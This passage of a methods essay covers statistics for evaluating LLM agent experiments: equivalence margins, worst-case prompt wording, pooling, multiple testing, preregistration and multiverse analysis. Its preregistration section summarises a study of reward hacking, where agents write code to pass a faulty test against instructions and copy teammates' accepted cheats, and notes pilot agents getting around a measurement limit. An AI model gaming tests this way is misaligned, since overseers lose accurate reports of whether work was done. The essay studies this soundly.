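Some published margins have a clear rationale. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight top-scoring models in pairs, using a margin of 5 points. These models score 30 to 48 points above the next group, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can apply their own standard.

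When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to examine. With 20 games per condition, this would be about 23 points. That margin accurately reflects what the study can do, but few operators would call an agent robust if a warning might raise its break rate by 20 points.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should use tools instead of longer reasoning, shows two ways an equivalence claim can fall short. Its equivalence margin is 5 points, which is also the smallest effect the paper counts as real, so a finding of equivalence and a finding of a real effect can overlap. The test also rests on only three runs, and according to the paper, the differences between them come from the server's behaviour, not from independent sampling.

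### Two robustness checks on cooperation

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games, including Weakest Link and Public Goods. They scored behaviour from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the outcome when players look only after themselves). To check the effect of wording, they compared two prompts over 25,925 complete games. Scores were 0.007 higher with the standard prompt (95% interval 0.000 to 0.014).

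Kumar and colleagues conclude that wording has no credible effect because the interval touches zero. The interval's upper end is a better reason, since it is only 1.4% of the scale. Even if the effect is real, it is far too small to matter on average, and this result would pass an equivalence test with any reasonable margin.

However, the average covers all the models and games. If the effect of the rewording varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.10, about a third of the models would shift by more than a tenth of the scale, and the average could still be 0.007. The study also tested only one alternative prompt, so it can't show how much other wordings would matter.

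It is unclear how different the two prompts were. The paper describes the change as "Now make your decision" becoming "Please make your decision now", which is a very small rewording. But the prompts in its appendix describe some of the games in quite different words and sometimes give different facts. In Public Goods, one version divides the group's pool among eight members and the other among five. In Weakest Link, one version mentions ten players and the other "7 other participants". If the models saw these texts, the check tested more than a paraphrase, and the tiny average effect is more impressive than the paper suggests.

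The evidence for another "no effect" result in the same paper is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that, in contrast to earlier work, models with extended reasoning are no more selfish on average. The estimate is 0.021, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.110, so reasoning could move models as much as 11% of the way from the best group outcome to the selfish one. The interval is wide because the comparison is between different models, and there are only 41 of them, despite the 25,925 games.

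In the earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy can join a group that allows rewards and punishments or one that does not. Models built for reasoning often contributed little. To check whether this depended on the prompt, the researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a "community project" and ran this version once with each of two models. They compared these runs with averages over five runs of the original prompt.

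Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 of its 20 tokens per round under the original prompt and 18.79 under the story. The share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding (contributing 5 tokens or fewer) fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. According to the paper, the story "did not significantly alter the core behaviors" of either model.

A permutation test comparing one run with five can't give a p-value below 1/6, so no result could have been significant. If the standard deviation between runs is 25 points, the 95% margin of error for o1-mini's 23.6-point fall is ±76 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

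The check does support a more modest claim. The finding that Llama is more cooperative than o1-mini looks robust, although the extent of o1-mini's free-riding does not. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran each model once under six changes to the rules, such as weaker punishments and larger endowments. Llama contributed more than o1-mini in all six, and the free-riding figures imply that it did so under the story as well. If the two models were equally cooperative, the chance of Llama contributing more all seven times would be 1 in 128.

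### Robust on average or in the worst wording

An average can hide a bad exception. If nine wordings leave the break rate unchanged and a tenth raises it by 50 percentage points, the average increase is only 5 points. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found a milder case in a test of social bias. Paraphrasing changed a model's overall accuracy by less than 2%, but switching sentences between the active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

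The average is the right measure for a company that runs thousands of agents under many prompts and cares about the total number of broken promises. The worst wording matters more if a single failure would be a disaster, or if someone who benefits from broken promises can choose the wording.

The worst wording is hard to find. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to predict it from a model's own probabilities or preferences mostly failed. The worst wording tends to lie far from the original in the model's internal representation, so a set of near-copies will probably miss it.

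### Why the worst wording looks worse than it is

Suppose ten wordings all have a true break rate of 30%, and the evaluator plays five games under each. If the standard deviation between games is 25 percentage points, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 47% by chance alone.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, describe the same effect on AI leaderboards, where the top score is partly luck. They estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, is 0.9 points too high. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason. The error is much larger in a commitment study because it has far fewer games per wording than a leaderboard has tasks.

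Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the overall mean, and by more when the estimate is noisy:

pooled estimate = overall mean + *B* × (wording mean − overall mean)

*B* = σ_w² ÷ (σ_w² + σ_g² ÷ *G*).

With a σ_w of 10 points, a σ_g of 25 points and five games per wording, *B* is 0.44. If the overall mean is 30%, a wording with an observed rate of 52% gets a pooled estimate of about 40%. With 20 games, *B* is 0.76 and the pooled estimate is about 47%. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea when they estimate how cooperative each model is.

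The evaluator has to estimate σ_w from the data, which is hard with few wordings. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a flexible distribution to the success rates of many prompts at once. With 300 observed answers on the MMLU exam, their estimate of how scores vary across prompts had an average error of 3.7 points, versus 8.5 for a comparable method. They assume the answers under each prompt are independent, so a commitment study would have to treat each game, rather than each decision, as one answer.

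Pooling is a good way to answer one question but a bad way to answer another. The table shows the average result for ten wordings, in points above the overall mean, with the same σ_w and σ_g.

| Games per wording | Highest raw estimate | True rate of the wording that looks worst | True rate of the worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 18 | 13 | 15 |
| 100 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

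The highest pooled estimate matches the third column on average. It is a fair estimate for the wording that looks worst but understates the highest true rate among the ten, because with few games the wording that looks worst is often not the one with that rate. To estimate the highest true rate, the evaluator can use the fitted model to simulate many plausible sets of ten true rates, take the highest in each set, and report the range.

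Playing new games under the suspicious wording is simpler than shrinking the estimates and needs no statistical model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares the two approaches for programs that repeatedly pick the best-scoring version of a prompt. Shrinking the estimates removed most of the bias on average but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings, while scoring the chosen prompt on new questions gave unbiased estimates.

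### Many models, games and rounds

Three models and six sets of rules give 18 comparisons between pressure and no pressure. Testing each of ten rounds separately raises that to 180, and about nine of those would be significant at the 5% level even if pressure had no effect. Whether the evaluator has to correct for this depends on the claim.

A claim that pressure matters in at least one test needs a correction for multiple testing, because every extra test adds a chance of a false positive. Holm's method is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. With *m* tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ *m*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models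 that grade other models' answers, uses Holm for its four main comparisons and Benjamini-Hochberg for the individual results, which it treats as exploratory.

To test for differences in individual rounds, the evaluator can run a permutation test that shuffles whole games between groups, recording the largest difference in any round for each shuffle. An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of those maximums. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the dependence between rounds.

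A claim that cooperation is robust in all six games needs no correction for multiple testing, because the evaluator makes it only if all six equivalence tests pass. If cooperation is not robust in one of the games, that game's test will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other five to pass cannot raise that chance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the same argument for not correcting the two halves of an equivalence test.

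Requiring all six tests to pass lowers power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all six will pass only 26% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 175 games per condition instead of 107, or 2,100 games in total for one model.

### Can a finite set of wordings show robustness?

No experiment can establish that agents cooperate under every possible wording of a prompt, though a single counterexample can refute that claim. There is no limit to the number of wordings, so a sceptic can always point out that the next one might change the result.

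A claim that cooperation is robust can be limited to a stated population of wordings, the narrowest being the wordings the evaluator tested. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that evaluators often build their test set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. This suits a company that will use only 20 approved prompts. The choice of wordings then adds no sampling error, though the games still do.

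A wider population might be "paraphrases that these three models produce from this prompt and that pass our check for meaning". If the evaluator draws wordings at random from it, the results support conclusions about untested paraphrases in that population, but not about a new framing or persona.

Even within such a population, showing that nearly all wordings are safe takes far more games than showing that the average is. If the warning shifted the break rate by 10 points or more under at least 10% of the wordings, 31 randomly drawn wordings would have less than a 5% chance of all passing an equivalence test. Passing all 31 would therefore be good evidence that more than 90% of the wordings are safe. For a truly robust model to have an 80% chance of passing all 31, each wording needs about 235 games per condition. That comes to about 14,600 games, or $9,700 at Shi and colleagues' average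 price, compared with 320 games for the claim about the average.

One of the two claims can also be true while the other is false. If the warning has no effect on average and τ is 6.3 points, the warning still shifts the break rate by more than 10 points, up or down, under about 11% of wordings.

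## Preregistering the evaluation

A significance test at the 5% level gives false positives 5% of the time only if the evaluator would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If the evaluator chooses the test after seeing the results, the true rate is higher, and readers usually can't tell by how much. A preregistration is a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, design and analysis that the evaluator files before collecting data, so readers can check whether the reported test was the planned one.

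### How choices made after seeing results cause false positives

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and the researchers reported that the Beatles song made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The participants and the statistics were real, but the researchers had made several undisclosed choices to get this result.

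They also simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of several analyses was significant at the 5% level. The middle column of the table gives a similar choice in a commitment study, where each observation is a game.

| Choice in the simulation | Similar choice in a commitment study | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | Test the break rate, the share of games with a break, and a combined score | 9.5% |
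| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | Play 10 more games per condition | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test its interaction with the treatment | Adjust for speaking order, or test its interaction with pressure | 11.7% |
| Report all three conditions or any two | Compare any of no warning, a mild one and a strong one | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post, points out that no single choice raises the false-positive rate above 12.6%, and argues that using all four in every study would amount to fraud. The 60.7% rate is an extreme case, but combining only the first three choices gives 30.9%, and each is easy to justify on its own.

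An evaluator can also raise the false positive rate while running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that this happens whenever different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. Suppose a warning has no overall effect on the break rate, but breaks rise in the last three rounds. The evaluator tests only those rounds, on the grounds that pressure matters most near the end. If breaks had risen in the first round instead, the evaluator could have tested that round, on the grounds that pressure matters most before agents know their partners. The false positive rate is higher than for a single test chosen in advance because either pattern could have produced a positive result.

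The same flexibility can produce false claims of robustness. Suppose a warning truly raises the break rate by 10 points under each of ten wordings, and an evaluator tests separately whether the rise under each wording is below 10 points. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An evaluator who reported only the wordings that passed would therefore have a 40% chance of making a false claim of robustness.

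### Choices that arise in commitment games

When announcements are numbers, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a break. Shi and colleagues count any difference, so an agent that announces 3 tokens and contributes 5 is counted as breaking its announcement, even though the group benefits. The evaluator could instead count only contributions below the announced amount, or measure the average shortfall.

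These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose agents announce a contribution of 5 tokens 100 times in each of two conditions. Without pressure, they contribute 4 tokens in 20 cases and 5 in the rest. With pressure, they contribute nothing in 10 cases and 5 in the rest. Pressure halves the break rate, from 20% to 10%, but raises the average shortfall from 0.2 tokens to 0.5.

Researchers may also have plausible reasons to drop the first round, when agents have no history to react to, or the last, when they have no future cooperation to protect. But Shi and colleagues found that the payoff gaps between models appeared in the first round, so dropping it would discard the start of the effect. Keeping the first round can also hide an effect. Claude broke every first-round announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, so pressure could not raise its break rate there. If pressure added 11 points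 in each of the other nine rounds, the ten-round average would rise by only 9.9, just under a 10-point margin.

Testing repeatedly to decide when to stop collecting data raises the false positive rate, even if the analysis never changes. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with 20 observations per condition and tested again after each new one, up to 50, got a false positive 16.3% of the time. Starting with 10 raised this to 22.1%. The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of games in advance. An evaluator who wants to check the results halfway can plan to test at a significance level of about 2.9% both then and at the end, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

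### How unreadable replies can lower cooperation

In the three-persona Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the program records a defection if it still can't read an action after one retry. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule conservative because it avoids dropping games.

The rule lowers the cooperation rate directly and can also start a chain of retaliation. The table shows both effects for two agents that always try to cooperate over ten rounds. In the last column, both agents defect for the rest of the game after any recorded defection.

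| Replies unreadable after the retry | Cooperation if agents ignore defections | Cooperation if they never forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 91% |
| 2% | 98% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 63% |

A prompt format that made just 2% of replies unreadable could therefore seem to lower cooperation by 18 points. The rule is unlikely to explain the study's main result, a drop of about 76 points when the persona changed from sentences to bullets. Even with unforgiving agents, a drop that large would require about a fifth of replies to be unreadable after a retry, which is a lot for leading models returning a short structured answer. Ye and colleagues log whether the program could read each reply, so they can check this directly.

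In a commitment game, the direction of the error depends on what the agent announced. If the program fills in "cheap dish", it records a kept promise when the agent announced the cheap dish and a broken promise when the agent announced the expensive one.

### A model preregistration

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for such studies. Researchers use it to specify the exact model version, all settings, the word-for-word prompts, the history of pilot tests, the rules for handling malformed replies and refusals, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. The table applies these ideas to the claim that competitive pressure raises the break rate by less than 10 points. The values are examples.

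| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the Diner's Dilemma, a warning that the operator will replace the lowest earner raises the break rate of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents by less than 10 percentage points, averaged over paraphrases |
| Model | The provider's full version identifier, the access route and the planned dates |
| Settings | Temperature 1, extended reasoning off, a fixed limit on reply length; complete code and base prompts attached |
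| Wordings | 40 paraphrases, drawn at random after registration from a larger pool that has passed a check for meaning; each appears with and without the warning |
| Games | Four per wording in each condition, 320 in total; ten rounds, no memory of earlier games, a separate seed for each game, random running order |
| Primary measure | Share of a game's 50 announcements that differ from the action, over all ten rounds |
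| Unit of analysis | One average difference per wording, calculated from game means |
| Test and margin | One-sided t-test on the 40 differences at the 5% level, against a margin of 10 points, with the practical reason for that margin |
| Unreadable replies | Two retries with the same prompt; after that, the game ends and counts as failed |
| Exclusions | Failed games only; a second analysis counts every announcement in them as broken with the warning and kept without it |
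| Stopping rule | Stop after 320 attempted games; no comparison of the conditions before then |
| Secondary analysis | The same test without the first round, reported whatever the result |
| Exploratory results | Everything else, labelled as exploratory, with no claim of confirmation |
| Pilot history | Every model, warning and prompt tried so far, with the results |

This design has about 95% power if τ is 6.3 points and 90% if τ is 12, assuming a σ_g of 25 points and no true effect. It would cost about $430 at Shi and colleagues' price for Claude.

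The plan should also specify how to interpret each possible result, including that a 90% interval containing 10 points is inconclusive. Otherwise, an evaluator could describe an interval from 3 to 12 points as "broadly robust".

Ending a game after repeated unreadable replies is less convenient than dropping a single answer, but the other agents can't continue until they see an action. The second analysis bounds how much the failed games could change the estimated effect. If 2% of games fail in each condition, the worst case raises the estimate by about 2 points. This analysis follows Simmons and colleagues' recommendation to report results with excluded observations put back in.

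An evaluator can depart from the plan for a good reason, such as a program error, but should report the change and, where possible, the result of the original analysis.

### A preregistered programme of 17 experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is one of the largest preregistered studies of groups of AI agents. It reports 17 experiments, six main models and 20,111 agents. The study tests whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent gets a programming problem with one faulty test, so honest code always fails. The instructions forbid writing code just to satisfy the test and tell agents to report it if they cannot complete the task.

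In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a range of predicted results for each hypothesis. Vaid dated later amendments and gave a reason for each. Vaid plans to release the protocols when the article is published. A public registry would have been stronger because outsiders could check the dates without relying on Vaid's records.

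Registering the experiments one at a time let Vaid learn from surprises. In the second experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid registered a new experiment and traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence in their instructions cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. After the first experiment, Vaid also improved the program that detects cheating, which raised the share of its flags that were correct from 78% to at least 99% in the next six experiments.

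In the pooled analysis, the odds of cheating were 119 times higher after exposure to an accepted cheat. Vaid planned this analysis after the experiments, though before fitting the first pooled model, and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

The count of 20,111 agents is higher than the number of distinct agents because it includes an agent once for each round it works. The largest experiment contributes 9,167 to the total but has only 2,292 agents, in 12 networks. 16,129 of the 20,111 come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

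Vaid's tests compare conditions within each programming problem but otherwise treat agents as independent. That is reasonable for most of the agents, which worked separately from the same planted record. A typical condition had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems, so a claim about programming problems in general rests on 14 examples. The difference between 4% and 94% is too large for this to matter much.

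Agents in the networks read their neighbours' code, so they should not be treated as independent. After three rounds, 30% of agents had cheated in networks where honest members stayed silent, compared with 12% where honest members posted warnings. Each figure covers 764 agents, but the published counts imply only four networks per figure. A permutation test on whole networks could not give a p-value below 2/70, or 2.9%, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence that warnings help is stronger than this limit suggests, because separate experiments with smaller teams also support the finding.

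Other registered studies show how researchers can change a plan openly. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which tests how agents choose measurements when results are noisy, registered a limit on repeated measurements. It withdrew the limit before the main run, after agents in trials had got around it by proposing new items, most of which were unusable. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a system for regulating agents' simulated emotions, froze the results for its first set of models before registering the addition of another. Readers can therefore check that the extra model did not turn a failed result into a successful one.

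### Secret trial runs

The most serious objection to preregistration is that an evaluator can run several versions of a study in private and then register the one that works. With human participants that would be slow and expensive, but 320 games cost a few hundred dollars. Vaccaro quotes an argument by John Horton and colleagues that registration has little value when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for results in secret, which makes registration more necessary. The template requires evaluators to disclose pilot tests, but this works only if they are honest.

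A better safeguard is to make the final test depend on something that did not exist at registration. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They tested this on two tasks where they knew the correct answer. One asked models to identify AI-written reviews among 100 from 2020, which they assumed were all human-written. The other asked which of two days of food records had fewer calories, where the later day should have fewer half the time.

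Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful "hack" if it produced a false effect of at least 3 percentage points. The false effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food records. In their own preregistered run, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

Most of the food "hacks" look like luck. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach the 3-point threshold about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations reached it, and combinations that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time. A fresh sample of food records might have revealed this just as well. For the reviews, the corresponding figures are 12% and 26%, so some of the bias carried over between models.

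To test a claim about language models in general, an evaluator can wait for a new model, and the median wait in this study was only 10.3 days. For a claim about a specific model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator can instead draw fresh wordings after registration, using a public random number that nobody could have known in advance. An evaluator who secretly ran a trial beforehand might learn the likely answer, but couldn't use it to pick a favorable set of wordings for the final test.

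An evaluator can still choose a favourable design when the wordings are fresh. Someone who secretly tried five warnings could register the mildest one and truthfully report that it had little effect. The claim should therefore name the exact warning, or an outsider should choose it. An independent team can also repeat the study with its own wordings. If the true effect is 10 points, the chance that both teams would wrongly conclude it is smaller is at most 0.25%, provided each uses a valid 5% test and the teams don't share any errors.

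### Models that change after registration

A model named in a registered plan may later behave differently or disappear. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and access date, and keeping complete logs because a provider may change a model without changing its name. For models with downloadable weights, researchers can record a code that identifies the exact file.

The evaluator can also register a small set of baseline games to repeat at the start, middle and end of the study to help reveal gradual change. The evaluator should state in the plan what they will do if the provider withdraws the model partway through. They might report the incomplete study, for example, but should not finish it with a newer version without disclosing the switch. A later rerun tests whether the result still holds and should carry its own date.

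### A registered mistake is still a mistake

Preregistration can't make a bad measure accurate. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a preregistered study in which agents handled customer-service tasks by changing a database. To score an attempt, the benchmark's program replaced the agent's database with the correct solution and did not restore it. Chen's own program then read the database and often credited the agent with the benchmark's solution.

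Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 attempts from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' scores fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own program did not inflate scores, because it never read the database again.

Tests with known answers can catch such errors before registration. Chen's checks include an agent that does nothing, which must fail, and the reference solution, which must pass. A commitment study can use some scripted agents that always do what they announce and others that never do. The measured break rates should be exactly 0% and 100%.

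Outside review can find problems that such tests miss, such as an unsuitable margin or the wrong unit of analysis. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before data collection. If they approve, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The review improves the design, and the agreement to publish removes much of the incentive to search for an exciting result. A company that needs an answer within days could instead ask two outside researchers to review its plan.

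### Running many reasonable analyses

Even a plan written in good faith specifies only one of many possible combinations of analysis choices. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination and reports all the results. A specification curve displays those results in order of size and shows which choices led to each one.

In a Public Goods study, three definitions of a broken commitment, four choices about the first and last rounds, and three treatments of failed games would give 36 analyses of the same games. Running all 36 would take almost no extra compute. Varying the model, temperature or prompt requires new games, so evaluators have to be more selective about those changes.

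Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 specifications. These combined nine models with different prompts, questions and ways of handling outliers. The measured effect ranged from below zero to above 1, while the typical range for people is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and presented a selected result as if it were general.

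Much of that range may reflect real differences between models and questions, though, since the treatment of outliers was the only pure analysis choice. A useful specification curve separates these two sources of variation. In a commitment study, it would show differences between Claude and Llama separately from differences caused by dropping unreadable replies, because the latter mean that the result depends on how the data were analyzed.

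Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction in their "audit card", a form on which researchers register the changes they will test and what would count as preserving the claim. The claim may need a narrower scope if a result changes with the social conditions, whereas a result that changes when equivalent text is laid out differently depends on the implementation.

Running many analyses does not replace preregistration. Thomas and colleagues consider such robustness checks inadequate protection against p-hacking, because the researcher still chooses which ones to report. If 30 of 36 analyses of the same games support a claim, that does not make the claim 83% likely, since all 36 could be wrong if the games were unrepresentative by chance.

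The two methods work well together if the evaluator registers the full set of analyses and names one as the main test. To claim robustness, the evaluator could also require the effect to stay below the margin in every registered analysis. This standard is demanding, but it prevents the evaluator from choosing a convenient definition of a broken promise afterwards.
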